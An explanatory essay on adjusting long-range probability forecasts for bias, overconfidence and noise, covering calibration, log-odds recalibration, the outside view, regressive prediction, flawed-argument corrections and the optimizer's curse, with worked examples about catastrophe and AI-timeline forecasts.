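# Correcting long-range forecasts for bias, overconfidence and pessimism

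## What does it mean to correct a forecast from the outside?

A forecaster normally estimates the probability of an event by studying its causes, its history and what would have to go wrong first. Correcting a forecast from the outside means changing that probability for reasons that concern the forecaster, her sources or the way someone asked her the question. Psychologists, statisticians and philosophers have written about such corrections. People who forecast wars, pandemics or the progress of artificial intelligence often make them, mostly by intuition.

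Suppose a forecaster spends a year studying the evidence about some catastrophe and concludes that it has a 40% chance of happening by 2100. She then learns that her past estimates on other questions tended to be too high, that people have raised similar alarms before and the disasters did not happen, that most of those who study the question chose it because they were already worried, and that people give a different answer when a colleague words the question differently. None of these facts is about the catastrophe itself, and learning them doesn't change how likely it is. Still, most people in her place would feel that they should reconsider the 40%.

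Her 40% is a first estimate, the probability or date that a forecaster reaches from evidence and arguments about the event itself. A correction is a change she makes to it for reasons about the forecaster, the source or the method. The result after all corrections is the adjusted estimate, which many writers call an all-things-considered view. Evidence about the event can be hard to distinguish from a reason for a correction. For example, how often pandemics have killed millions is evidence about pandemics and belongs in the first estimate, but how often people who predicted such pandemics turned out to be right is a reason for a correction.

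Members of the effective altruism movement have a similar pair of terms. The EA Forum's *Independent impression* defines an independent impression as a belief formed without deferring to what others believe, and traces the idea to a 2008 blog comment in which Rolf Nelson complained that it had no accepted name. A first estimate also leaves out corrections for the forecaster's own record and for the wording of the question. Keeping the two numbers separate helps people avoid counting the same opinion twice. Suppose Ann's first estimate is 40% and Bob's is 60%, and both believe in splitting the difference. Bob hears Ann's number, moves to 50% and reports that. Ann averages his 50% with her 40% and gets 45%. They followed the same rule from the same two starting points but ended five points apart, because the number Bob reported already included Ann's estimate.

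Some forecasting groups now publish both their model's output and their adjusted forecast. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) produces dates for milestones such as the full automation of coding, and the group separately lists its all-things-considered forecasts, which adjust the model's dates.

### Should news about the forecaster count at all?

Philosophers call this kind of news higher-order evidence, and they disagree about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* opens with the usual example. A pilot named Aisha correctly works out from her gauges and maps that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. Then she notices that at her altitude she risks hypoxia, a lack of oxygen that damages reasoning while the sufferer still feels clear-headed. She knows that pilots in this condition get such sums right only half the time.

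Maria Lasonen-Aarnio, among others, holds that Aisha should stay confident about the fuel, because her altitude has no bearing on how much is in the tank and the gauges support her conclusion as strongly as before. Opponents answer that it would be reckless to fly on. They add that if Aisha may trust her answer despite the altimeter, she may do so on every flight, count each answer as a success because she believes it, and end up with an excellent record that she never checked against anything. This second objection looks decisive for forecasting, because someone who uses the reasoning under suspicion to dismiss evidence of her own unreliability can never learn from a record.

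How much weight to give the news is harder to settle. One proposal, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt*, is to treat one's beliefs like thermometer readings and trust them as far as the instrument is reliable. In its simplest form, a person who learns that people in her condition are right 60% of the time should be 60% confident in whatever she concluded. But suppose Anton and Ana reason from the same evidence to opposite conclusions, Anton well and Ana badly. If both learn the 60% figure and follow the rule, they become equally confident in their opposite answers, even though Anton reasoned better. Sliwa and Horowitz tried to repair the rule by applying the 60% to the conclusion that the evidence supports. Ana cannot follow the repaired rule, because she doesn't know that she has misread the evidence.

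A forecaster with a long record is better off than either of them. She can look up how often she was right at each level of confidence, so her corrected forecast still depends largely on her original estimate.

### Calibration, the Brier score and log-odds

A forecaster is calibrated when her stated probabilities match how often the events happen, so that about 70% of the events she gives a 70% chance do happen. If she gave 90% to forty events and thirty of them happened, her "90%" has so far meant 75%. A calibration curve plots the observed frequency against the stated probability for every level of confidence, and for a perfectly calibrated person it is a straight line on which the two are equal.

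A forecaster can be calibrated without being informative, since anyone who always gives the long-run average will be calibrated. The Brier score measures accuracy more broadly. For a yes-or-no question it is (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecaster's score is the average over all her questions, and lower is better. The forecast of 40% would score 0.36 if the catastrophe happened and 0.16 if it did not. Someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25 regardless of the outcomes.

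Corrections to probabilities usually work on a third scale, log-odds, which is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, and 40% has log-odds of about −0.41. The scale is useful because subtracting a fixed number of percentage points can give an impossible probability. Taking 15 points off 40% gives 25%, but taking 15 points off 2% gives −13%. Subtracting 0.69 from the log-odds instead halves the odds at any starting probability, which moves 40% to 25%, 90% to about 82% and 2% to about 1%.

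### Bias, overconfidence and noise

A forecaster can be unreliable in different ways. She may have a directional bias, which means she tends to err to one side, for example by setting risks too high or dates too early. She may be overconfident, with probabilities too close to 0 or 1, or ranges too narrow, for the accuracy she achieves. Or her estimates may be noisy, varying for reasons unrelated to the outcome, such as her mood or the last article she read.

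*Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) explains bias and noise with a game in which a researcher tosses a fair coin twice and forecasters give the probability of two heads. The forecasts in the table come from the paper, and the frequencies and Brier scores follow by arithmetic.

| Forecaster | Her forecasts | How often two heads follow | Brier score | Score after correction |
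|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows only that the coin is fair | always 25% | 25% | 0.188 | none needed |
| Believes the coin lands heads 60% of the time | always 36% | 25% | 0.200 | 0.188 (says 25%) |
| Sees the first toss | 0% or 50% | 0% or 50% | 0.125 | none needed |
| Sees the first toss and mistakes an unrelated toss for the second | 0% or 100% | 17% or 50% | 0.250 | 0.167 (says 17% or 50%) |

The forecaster in the last row has no directional bias, since her forecasts average 25%, which is the true rate. She is badly overconfident all the same: when she is certain of two heads, she is right half the time. Noise that she does not know about has made her so. Although she has real information about the first toss, she scores worse than the person who knows nothing, and a correction that uses only her past record puts her ahead again. (Overconfidence has other sources too. A forecaster can simply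 put too much weight on sound evidence.)

Each fault needs a different correction, and the corrections can move the 40% forecast in opposite directions. If the forecaster's odds have typically been twice too high, she should halve them, which gives 25%. If instead she is overconfident, so that her log-odds are twice as far from zero as they should be, she should halve the log-odds, which raises the forecast to 45%. If her estimate is noisy, she can average it with independent estimates or shrink it, which means moving it towards a base rate or some other anchor. Moving it halfway to a base rate of 5% on the log-odds scale gives about 16%. How far to shrink depends on how noisy the estimate is, and there is a formula for calculating it.

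Averaging forecasts does little to reduce a bias that all the forecasters share. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured the directional bias of three language models as the mean of forecast minus outcome over resolved questions. The biases were +0.118, +0.071 and +0.140, so all three models overestimated how likely events were. Averaging their forecasts still leaves a bias of about +0.11. Because averaging leaves shared bias largely in place, *Partial Information Framework* (2015) proposes removing bias from the forecasts before combining them.

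People tend to look for bias first, perhaps because it makes a better story. Satopää and colleagues note that hubris or prejudice can explain bias, while noise has no such explanation. Yet when they analysed four years of geopolitical forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community, they found that training in probabilistic reasoning, working in teams and tracking talent each improved accuracy mainly by reducing noise. This was true even of training meant to remove biases. A later analysis of tournament forecasts, *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, attributes the benefit of simple averaging almost entirely to noise reduction. These findings don't show that noise also dominates in forecasts about 2100, but they are a reason not to assume that inaccurate forecasters are biased.

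A Brier score alone does not show what is wrong with a set of forecasts. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compared versions of a language model trained with different scoring rules as the reward, and found that similar improvements in Brier score came from different mixtures of less bias, more information and less noise.

Of the four things the forecaster learned, her own run of high estimates is the clearest evidence of directional bias. Her field is full of worried people, which suggests a bias in what she has been reading, and perhaps in her own judgment. The effect of wording could be bias or noise, depending on whether one wording reliably produces higher answers. The failed alarms are the hardest to classify, because people who give disasters a 10% chance should expect nine in ten of them not to happen.

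### The inside view and the outside view

In the 1970s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman assembled a team to write a school textbook on judgement and decision making. After about a year he asked everyone to write down how long a finished draft would take, and the answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curricula, how similar teams had fared. According to Kahneman's *Beware the 'inside view'*, Fox said that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. Fox's own estimate a few minutes earlier had been similar to everyone else's. The book took eight more years. Kahneman calls the close match with Fox's range for other teams a fluke and relies on the general argument instead.

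*Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) is the best-known statement of the distinction between the inside view and the outside view. A forecaster taking the inside view works from the details of the case, including its plan and the scenario she imagines. A forecaster taking the outside view sets those details aside and uses the statistics of a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to supply a base rate. Kahneman and Lovallo blamed the inside view for overly optimistic forecasts.

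Two experiments by Buehler, Griffin and Ross, which LessWrong's *Inside/Outside View* summarises, show the mechanism on a small scale. Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline, on average, but finished one day before it. When asked when they had finished similar work in the past, they said one day before the deadline, so they had the right statistic but did not use it. In the other experiment, students who first pictured how, where and when they would do their Christmas shopping expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while a control group expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished three days before, so picturing the details made the forecasts worse. Essays and Christmas shopping recur every year in much the same form, but forecasters dispute which past cases, if any, resemble an unprecedented catastrophe.

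People have since come to use the terms for much more than reference classes. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), Daniel Kokotajlo listed what he had heard people call the outside view: extrapolating trends, deferring to surveys or markets, averaging several methods by intuition, and distrusting whatever sounds like science fiction. He made a similar list for the inside view, and one well-known model of AI timelines appeared on both. His rough guess was that only a fifth of uses involved a reference class.

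Kokotajlo objects to this usage because reference-class forecasting has evidence behind it, and people use its reputation to support corrections that have none. Someone who says "my community is biased towards early dates, so I'll move mine later" has chosen the size of the move by intuition and has probably not looked for biases in the other direction. Kokotajlo accepts that such a correction may be valid, but he wants people to call it bias correction and defend it as that. He seems right about this, and the point applies to each of the four reasons for moving the 40%.

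### Optimists and pessimists

The words "optimist" and "pessimist" are also ambiguous. When Kahneman calls his team's forecast optimistic, he means that they expected to finish early. Some writers on AI use "optimist" in that sense, for people who expect rapid technical progress, and "pessimist" for those who expect slow progress. Others use "optimist" for people who expect AI to turn out well and "pessimist" for those who expect it to end in disaster. A researcher who expects human-level AI within five years and thinks it will probably kill everyone is an optimist in the first sense and a pessimist in the second.

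Confusing the two meanings of "optimism" can reverse a correction. If the 40% is the probability of an AI catastrophe before 2100, correcting for optimism about progress lowers it, because the technology is then expected later and leaves less time for disaster, while correcting for optimism about danger raises it. Calling dates "early" or "late" and dangers "high-risk" or "low-risk" avoids the problem.

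### Why long range is the hard case

All the remedies above assume that the forecaster knows her errors, and at long range she mostly does not. Satopää and colleagues consider it difficult, "arguably impossible", to separate noise from bias in forecasts of a single event. That takes many resolved events. Suppose she gives 40% to a series of independent questions for which the right figure is 25%. She would need about forty outcomes before the gap reached two standard errors, the usual rough threshold for taking a difference seriously. This is feasible in a tournament, where questions resolve within months. With questions about 2100, she will not live to see the first outcome, and she would learn little from it anyway, since events with a 25% or 40% chance both usually fail to happen.

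The forecaster therefore has to base her correction on something else: her results on short-range questions, other people's forecasts, or a hunch about which way forecasts in her field tend to err. If she uses her short-range results, she has to assume that errors at one year resemble errors at seventy-five. If she relies on hunches, she will find that they conflict. "The future is hard to predict, so spread your dates more widely" would lead her to put more probability on the next few years, while "predictions that something extraordinary will happen soon have a bad record" would lead her to put less there. She won't see the outcome in time to learn which hunch deserved more weight.

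## How large should a correction be in principle?

Moving the 40% forecast halfway to a base rate of 5% gives about 16%, but nothing so far justifies going halfway. Statisticians work out how far to move by treating the first estimate as a noisy measurement. If a bathroom scale is typically off by 20 kilos, a surprising reading should hardly change what one already believed about a person's weight, but if it is typically off by 100 grams, the reading should replace that belief. To treat a forecast the same way, someone has to say how noisy it is and what she would have expected without it.

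### Regressive prediction

*Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977) sets out a procedure for correcting an expert's guess. Its main example is an editor predicting a novel's sales. He thinks only one in twenty comparable books impressed him more, so he predicts sales in the top 5%. That would be right if his impressions predicted sales perfectly. If they had nothing to do with sales, his best guess for every manuscript would be the average for books of its kind. His impressions are somewhere between useless and perfect as a guide to sales, so his prediction should fall between that average and the top 5%. People don't usually make this adjustment. *On the Psychology of Prediction*, also by Kahneman and Tversky, reports experiments in which people's numerical predictions were as extreme as the impressions behind them.

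The procedure has five steps. The expert chooses a reference class, finds the average and spread of its outcomes, makes an intuitive estimate from the details of the case, and assesses how well such estimates correlate with outcomes. Then he moves his estimate towards the class average:

corrected estimate = class average + ρ × (intuitive estimate − class average)

ρ is the correlation between the editor's estimates and outcomes. It is 0 if the two are unrelated and 1 if the estimates predict outcomes perfectly. If books of this kind sell 4,000 copies on average, the editor predicts 12,000 and ρ is 0.6, the corrected estimate is 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800 copies.

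An expert with records can calculate ρ, the correlation between predictions and outcomes, from past forecasts. Without records, Kahneman and Tversky suggest asking how often the expert could tell which of two manuscripts will sell more. An answer of 80% gives a rough estimate for ρ of 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. They warn that hindsight makes past outcomes look more predictable than they were, and that people remember the strong hunches that came true. Both errors inflate the estimate of ρ and make the correction too small.

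The expert may also have corrected his forecast somewhat already. To check, the analyst asks the editor what share of manuscripts impressed him more than this one and what share of books outsold the figure he predicted. If both answers are about 5%, he has turned his impression directly into a number, and the full correction applies. If 5% impressed him more but 20% outsold his prediction, he has already made part of the correction.

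One objection is that someone who follows this procedure will almost never predict an exceptional outcome. Kahneman and Tversky accept this, but answer that a fallible forecaster can identify a few exceptional cases only by wrongly labelling many others as exceptional. The objection is weaker when the forecast is a probability, because a forecaster who lowers the probability of a catastrophe from 40% to 16% still gives people reason to prepare for it.

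The correlation also determines how wide a range of outcomes should be. Under standard assumptions, the range for one case is √(1 − ρ²) times as wide as the range for its class, or 92% as wide when ρ = 0.4. So if 90% of comparable inventions took between 5 and 55 years, a forecaster with that much skill should give a 90% range about 46 years wide, compared with 50 years for someone who knows only the class. Kahneman and Tversky say that many of their students found it counter-intuitive that the range narrows so little.

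They also said that nobody had systematically evaluated the procedure, and they recognized that it was hard to apply to long-range questions. They proposed predicting England's share of the world market in urban transport systems in the year 2000 by starting from its current shares across many technologies and adjusting for the trend. They offered no comparable reference class for predicting the date of a cure for leukaemia, and thought the expert would have to rely on the details of the case alone.

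### Signal and noise

The Bayesian version replaces the correlation with two variances. Suppose the true values in a class vary around an average m with variance S, the signal. Each first estimate x equals the true value plus a random error with variance N, the noise. If both have normal distributions, the best estimate is

m + w × (x − m), where w = S / (S + N)

The weight w is the share of the variation between estimates that reflects real differences. Moving halfway is right when real differences and errors have equal variance, which makes w one half. If the typical error is twice the typical real difference, the variance of the errors is four times that of the real differences, and w is only one fifth.

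The weight w is easy to confuse with the correlation ρ, but w also depends on how widely the estimates vary relative to the outcomes. The editor matches his impressions to the range of sales, so his predictions vary as much as actual sales do, and w should equal ρ. If another forecaster's estimates consist of the truth plus noise, they vary more than the truth, and w should equal ρ². With a correlation of 0.6, the editor should keep 60% of his distance from the average, but the other forecaster should keep only 36% of hers.

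The "true value" of a probability is less obvious, since the catastrophe will either happen or not. Luke Muehlhauser, in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (2011), defines the true value of a decision as the one you would calculate with unlimited time, money and computing power. By analogy, the true probability of a catastrophe by 2100 is the figure the forecaster would reach if she could analyse today's evidence without limit, and noise is the difference between her forecast and that figure. If she asks several teams to do the analysis separately, their disagreement gives her only a minimum estimate of the noise, because teams that use the same data and assumptions will also share errors.

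### Log-odds and the missing anchor

For probabilities the usual correction has the same straight-line form on the log-odds scale:

new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds

The number a shifts every forecast in the same direction, and b spreads forecasts out if it is above 1 or draws them together if it is below 1. *Boldness-Recalibration for Binary Event Predictions* (Guthrie and Franck, 2024) estimates both from a forecaster's record by finding the values that make the observed outcomes most probable. Forecasts stay the same when a = 0 and b = 1, and their odds halve when a = −0.69 and b = 1.

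Suppose someone thinks forecasters are overconfident and sets b to 0.5, leaving a at 0, to make their forecasts more cautious. A forecast of 90% falls to 75%, as he intended. But a 2% forecast of a catastrophe has log-odds of −3.89, and halving that to −1.95 gives a probability of 12.5%, about six times the original. When a is 0 and b is not 1, only a forecast of 50% stays the same, so his correction implicitly pulls every other forecast towards 50%. Few people would give an unfamiliar catastrophe a 50% chance before looking at any evidence.

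To pull forecasts towards some other anchor, he has to write the anchor into the formula:

new log-odds = b × old log-odds + (1 − b) × anchor log-odds

*Prefrontal mechanisms combining rewards and beliefs in human decision-making*, a study of how people choose between uncertain rewards, uses this form and identifies the anchor as the probability that the formula leaves unchanged. An anchor of 1% has log-odds of −4.60, so a is −2.30 when b = 0.5. The table shows how three forecasts change when the forecast and the anchor are weighted equally.

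| First estimate | Anchor of 1% | Anchor of 10% | Anchor of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.4% | 4.5% | 12.5% |
| 40% | 7.6% | 21% | 45% |
| 90% | 23% | 50% | 75% |

Two people can agree that the 40% forecast is overconfident, and agree on b, but still correct it to 8% and 45% respectively because they chose different anchors. The direction of the correction depends on whether the anchor is above or below the forecast.

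If noise is the only fault, b is the weight w from the signal-and-noise formula. *Automatic and Fast Encoding of Representational Uncertainty Underlies the Distortion* describes a psychological model in which people do something similar, giving a less certain estimate less weight and a prior estimate more. The b that best fits a record can exceed 1 if the forecaster has been too timid, although w never can. Whether b is more often above or below 1 has to be measured.

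The number a also combines the anchor with a correction for directional bias. If a forecaster's log-odds run too high by d, then a = (1 − b) × anchor log-odds − b × d. Nobody can tell from a and b alone how much of a is anchor and how much is bias. This doesn't matter while she keeps answering the same kind of question. It matters if she uses the correction on a new subject, because she might overestimate there too, but the anchor would still be the old subject's base rate. Guthrie and Franck's main example is ice hockey, where the home team won 53% of games in the 2020–21 season. A correction for overconfident hockey forecasts will pull them towards roughly that figure, so someone who reused it for pandemics would be assuming that about half of all feared pandemics happen.

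### When the argument itself may be wrong

Some errors are not a matter of degree. A forecast may depend on an argument with a mistake in it that makes the conclusion worthless. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, considered this problem with safety reports on particle colliders in mind. When a report puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion, that is the chance of disaster provided the report's argument is sound. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, then

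P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not-A) × P(not-A)

P(X|A) is the report's own figure, the probability of the disaster X if the argument A is sound. P(X|not-A) is the fallback, the probability one would give the disaster after learning that the argument had failed. Suppose the report's figure is one in a billion, the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and the fallback is also one in a thousand. The chance of disaster is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

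The same formula can lower a forecast or raise it. If an argument implies that a catastrophe is 90% likely, and a reader gives the argument a 60% chance of being sound and would otherwise put the catastrophe at 5%, her adjusted estimate is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.56, or 56%. If a reassuring argument implies a risk of 0.01%, and she gives it a 99% chance of being sound and would otherwise put the risk at 1%, her adjusted estimate is 0.0001 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01, or about 0.02%, so a 1% doubt about the argument roughly doubles the estimated risk.

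Ord and colleagues expected the correction to barely change moderate probabilities, perhaps turning 10% into 10.001%. That is true when the argument behind a forecast is very unlikely to fail. But the 90% forecast falls by 34 points because the reader gave its argument a 0.4 chance of failing, which doesn't seem excessive for a long argument about something that has never happened.

Ord and colleagues estimate the probability that an argument is sound by multiplying the probabilities that its background theory is adequate, that the model built on that theory is adequate, and that the calculations are correct. Values of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.95 would give about 0.6. They also collected error rates from medicine and scientific publishing. Hospital staff get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong. One check of *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* found flaws in roughly 11% of statistical results. After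 allowing for uneven scrutiny between journals, researchers estimated that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would deserve retraction. Most of these errors were in work that somebody had tried to check, so speculative arguments about the far future probably fail more often.

The fallback is harder to estimate, and people tend to skip it. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies the argument to the Large Hadron Collider, suggests a one-in-10 or one-in-100 chance that the safety assessment is wrong, and concludes that this chance mostly sets the upper limit on the risk. The risk itself may be far lower, because an activity can be safe even if the argument for its safety is flawed. With a one-in-100 chance of a flaw and a fallback of one in a million, the flaw adds a risk of one in a hundred million. A second, independent argument also helps,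 because two such arguments that each have a 1% chance of failing will both fail only once in 10,000 cases.

The log-odds formula changes the collider report's estimate far less. If the report gets a weight of 0.999 and the fallback of one in a thousand gets a weight of 0.001, averaging their log-odds raises the one-in-a-billion risk by about 1%, whereas the argument-error formula multiplied it by a thousand. For the 90% forecast, the two methods nearly agree, at 54% and 56%. Averaging log-odds suits a forecaster who may be somewhat off in many small judgements, while the argument-error formula suits a forecast that depends on a single argument that is either sound or unsound. For very small probabilities, the choice of formula can matter more than any of the inputs.

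### The optimizer's curse

People often hear about an estimate because it stood out among many others, and this makes it likely to be too high even if nobody was biased. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave this effect its name. In its simplest example, an analyst estimates the value of three options that are all worth zero. Each estimate is unbiased, with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three averages 0.85, so whoever picks that option will be disappointed by that amount on average. With thirty options, the average disappointment is about 2.

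The same thing happens with dangers. Suppose a forecaster estimates the probabilities of thirty possible catastrophes, each with a true probability of 5%, and her log-odds estimates are unbiased but have a standard error of 1. Her highest estimate will typically be about 28%. If she publishes a warning about that catastrophe, she will overstate its probability more than fivefold, even though she has no tendency to exaggerate.

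The curse weakens as the true values of the options move further apart. When the true values of three options are one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, and at three standard deviations apart it is 0.07. Smith and Winkler (2007) published these figures in a correction after a reader questioned their simulation. The original paper had 0.22 instead of 0.54, so the curse is both larger and more persistent than they first thought. Even so, when the options are one standard deviation apart, the analyst picks the best one 73% of the time. The statistician Andrew Gelman also stresses, in *The optimizer's curse* (2026), that the choice itself may be perfectly good even though the estimate of its value is inflated. He relates this to the winner's curse, in which the lowest bidder for a contract has probably underestimated the costs.

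If some estimates are noisier than others, picking the highest one can also lead to the wrong choice. A commenter on Muehlhauser's article imagined ten boxes of gold coins, each labelled with an estimate of its contents. One is labelled 50, which is accurate to within a coin. The labels on the other nine are very rough, and the highest is 60. Those nine boxes actually hold 45 coins each, so anyone who picks the box labelled 60 gets about five fewer coins than they would have from the box labelled 50.

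Smith and Winkler's remedy is to set out a prior distribution for the true values, adjust each estimate towards it according to how noisy the estimate is, and only then compare the estimates. In the example of the thirty catastrophes, the true probabilities are all the same, so the signal variance is zero and all thirty estimates go back to 5%. If the prior is right, this adjustment also corrects for selection, so a forecaster who has shrunk her estimates properly shouldn't deduct anything more because she is looking at the highest one.

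### Karnofsky's adjustment and the trouble with priors

GiveWell, which recommends charities, met this problem in rough estimates that some charity did enormous good per dollar. Its co-founder Holden Karnofsky argued in *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011) that donors should adjust such estimates towards a prior, and that most who tried weren't adjusting nearly enough.

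Karnofsky began with a website that ranks beers. It treats every beer as if it had ten extra reviews at the site's average of 3.66 stars. A beer with three five-star reviews therefore scores about 3.97, and a beer with a hundred five-star reviews scores about 4.88. Charities have no count of reviews, so he proposed the signal-and-noise formula for them instead.

Karnofsky's most surprising result is that a more extravagant claim can have a smaller adjusted value. Suppose that, from experience, we expect the value of our actions to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and someone claims that a particular action is worth X, with a standard error that is also X. The weight on the claim is then 1/(X² + 1), and its adjusted value is X/(X² + 1). A claim of 1 is worth 0.5, a claim of 10 about 0.1 and a claim of 100 about 0.01. Someone who instead says "I'll assume there's a 99.99%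 chance this is nonsense" values the claim at X/10,000, which grows without limit as X grows. This is why Karnofsky distrusted people who multiplied their estimates by 10% or 1% and considered the result conservative. The right discount depends on how rough the estimate is, how strong the prior is and how far apart the two are, and people who pick a round number by feel ignore all three.

In the comments, Toby Ord agreed that estimates should be adjusted towards a prior, and mentioned *Probing the Improbable* as his own work on the subject. Karnofsky answered that the paper's method was one of those he was arguing against. Ord replied that the method is perfectly Bayesian but uses a prior with a different shape, because normal and log-normal distributions don't fit such cases. Karnofsky thought these distributions fitted better than Ord believed. The shape of the prior matters a great deal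 for forecasts of catastrophe. Under a normal prior, values many standard deviations from the average are practically impossible, so a rough argument for one will hardly change the estimate. The same argument can change it a lot under a prior that gives extreme values more probability. Karnofsky's result for large claims also depends on the error growing with the claim. If the standard error stayed at 1, a claim of 100 would be corrected to 50.

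Another commenter, David Barry, showed how strongly the prior expectation depends on the spread of the prior. He assumed that an estimate of $100 per life saved for a type of health programme described a charity in the top 5% of its kind. The prior expectation is then $260 per life if the middle 95% of such charities differ tenfold in cost-effectiveness, and $4,500 if they differ ten-thousandfold. Nobody in the discussion had data to show which spread was right.

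A former GiveWell analyst took this objection much further in Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer’s Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019). He accepts Bayesian adjustment for organisations that have records of many past estimates and their actual results. Without such records, he argues, people invent the prior, and the formula then makes a hunch look like a calculation. He would rather not represent ignorance as a probability distribution, and recommends checking whether a conclusion holds under several different models. Karnofsky had already conceded much of this, writing that a prior needs a reference class, that reference classes are debatable, and that he would rather state an intuition openly than use a formula that leaves out most of what he knows. Dario Amodei, who worked out the mathematics for Karnofsky's post, said in the comments that he meant the mathematics to show why explicit estimates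 mislead, and that using it in an actual calculation would be much harder.

The size of the correction depends on how widely the true log-odds of comparable catastrophes vary, which nobody has measured for catastrophes that have never happened. For a 40% forecast with an anchor of 5% and a standard error of 1 in log-odds, the adjusted estimate is 8% if the standard deviation of those true log-odds is 0.5, 16% if it is 1, and 29% if it is 2. The anchor is just as open to dispute. But leaving the forecast at 40% gives it a weight of 1, which assumes either that it contains no noise or that every probability was equally plausible beforehand. Both assumptions are harder to defend than any of the three standard deviations. The forecaster would do better to publish the 40% together with the range from 8% to 29% and the assumptions behind each figure.

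She can also make her estimate depend less on the prior by adding independent analyses. Karnofsky put much more weight on conclusions that several unrelated lines of analysis support, and the formula implies the same. If a second analysis, equally noisy but with independent errors, also gives 40%, the noise variance halves, and with a standard deviation of 1 the adjusted estimate rises from 16% to 22%. Four such analyses would raise it to 29%. If they all shared a key assumption, the gain would be smaller, and if that assumption were the only source of error, there would be no gain.

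## Are forecasters too confident or too cautious, and does recalibration help?

Recalibration means choosing the b in the log-odds formula from past forecasts with known outcomes, then applying it to new forecasts. People tend to be somewhat overconfident, so the best b for one person's forecasts is usually below 1, which moves them closer together. When many people's forecasts are averaged, the best b is usually above 1, which spreads the averages out. The right correction to the 40% forecast therefore depends partly on whether it came from one person or a group.

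### One person's forecasts

In *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017) studied three years of a tournament sponsored by a research agency of the US intelligence community. The 2,860 volunteers made 494,552 forecasts on 344 questions, such as who would win Taiwan's 2012 presidential election. Most questions resolved within a year, and the agency left out questions it thought too easy. The researchers compared the probability forecasters gave to the outcome they considered most likely with how often that outcome occurred. On average, forecasters were 65.4% sure and were right 63.3% of the time.

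That makes the forecasters overconfident by about two percentage points (the paper's abstract gives 3%), compared with an average of nine in a review of earlier studies, few of which involved forecasting. Their overconfidence was much greater at the top of the scale. They claimed certainty in 7.8% of their forecasts, and only 84% of those came true. Forecasts made with 95% confidence did better, coming true 90% of the time. Claims of certainty made early in a question's life were especially unreliable. The log-odds formula can't correct these forecasts, because 100% has infinite log-odds and stays at 100% for any positive b. The only remedy is to replace 100% with the rate at which "certain" forecasts have come true in the past.

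The researchers also randomly assigned people to work alone or in online teams of about 15, with or without an hour of training. The training taught people to look for base rates and average several opinions, warned them about overconfidence, and tested them and gave them feedback.

| Condition | Average confidence | Correct | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 |
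| Alone, trained | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 |
| Team, no training | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 |
| Team, trained | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 |

Training mostly lowered people's confidence, while teamwork mostly raised their accuracy. One hour of training helped for the whole forecasting year. These figures don't show whether training reduced bias or noise. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues used the BIN model, which splits an improvement in accuracy into less bias, more information and less noise, and found that training mainly reduces noise. That fits the fall in overconfidence here, since unrecognised noise makes people overconfident.

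People in their third year of forecasting were not measurably better calibrated than newcomers, even though they had received regular scores. People who rated themselves as experts on a question did no better than those who didn't. Moore and colleagues say they can't explain why their forecasters were so well calibrated from the start, so it is hard to know whether the same people would stay calibrated on questions that nobody will score for decades.

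Philip Tetlock's survey of political experts, *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), is less encouraging. According to Moore and colleagues, his experts were overconfident by 12 points on average, by more than 20 on long-term outcomes in their own fields, and by about 3 on short-term outcomes outside their fields. Someone who has spent a year studying one possible catastrophe resembles Tetlock's long-term experts more than the tournament's volunteers. But his experts also had no training in probability, no reward for accuracy and no prompt feedback, so the long horizon may explain only part of their overconfidence on long-term outcomes.

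Correcting for overconfidence alone would raise the 40% forecast only modestly, because the correction pulls forecasts toward 50%. A 40% chance of catastrophe amounts to 60% confidence that it won't happen, so reducing that confidence raises the forecast. The tournament's average gap corresponds to a b of about 0.86, which turns 40% into 41%. If experts who say 80% are right only 60% of the time, b is about 0.3 and the 40% becomes 47%.

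Comparing confidence with accuracy can also miss a directional bias. A forecaster whose odds are always double the correct odds gives 40% to events that happen 25% of the time and 70% to events that happen 54% of the time. On the 40% forecasts, she is 60% sure that the event won't happen and is right 75% of the time, so she looks 15 points underconfident. On the 70% forecasts, she looks 16 points overconfident. If she makes equal numbers of each, her average overconfidence is close to zero, even though all her forecasts are too high.

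### Why averages are too timid

Averaging forecasts makes them too cautious when the forecasters have different information. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2015) explain why in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, using a basket that holds a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Someone draws a coin at random, and two forecasters each see it land heads. Each should now give a 2/3 chance that the coin has two heads, and that is also the best combined forecast if they saw the same flip. If they saw different flips, the coin has landed heads twice, so the best combined forecast is 4/5, but the average of their forecasts is still 2/3.

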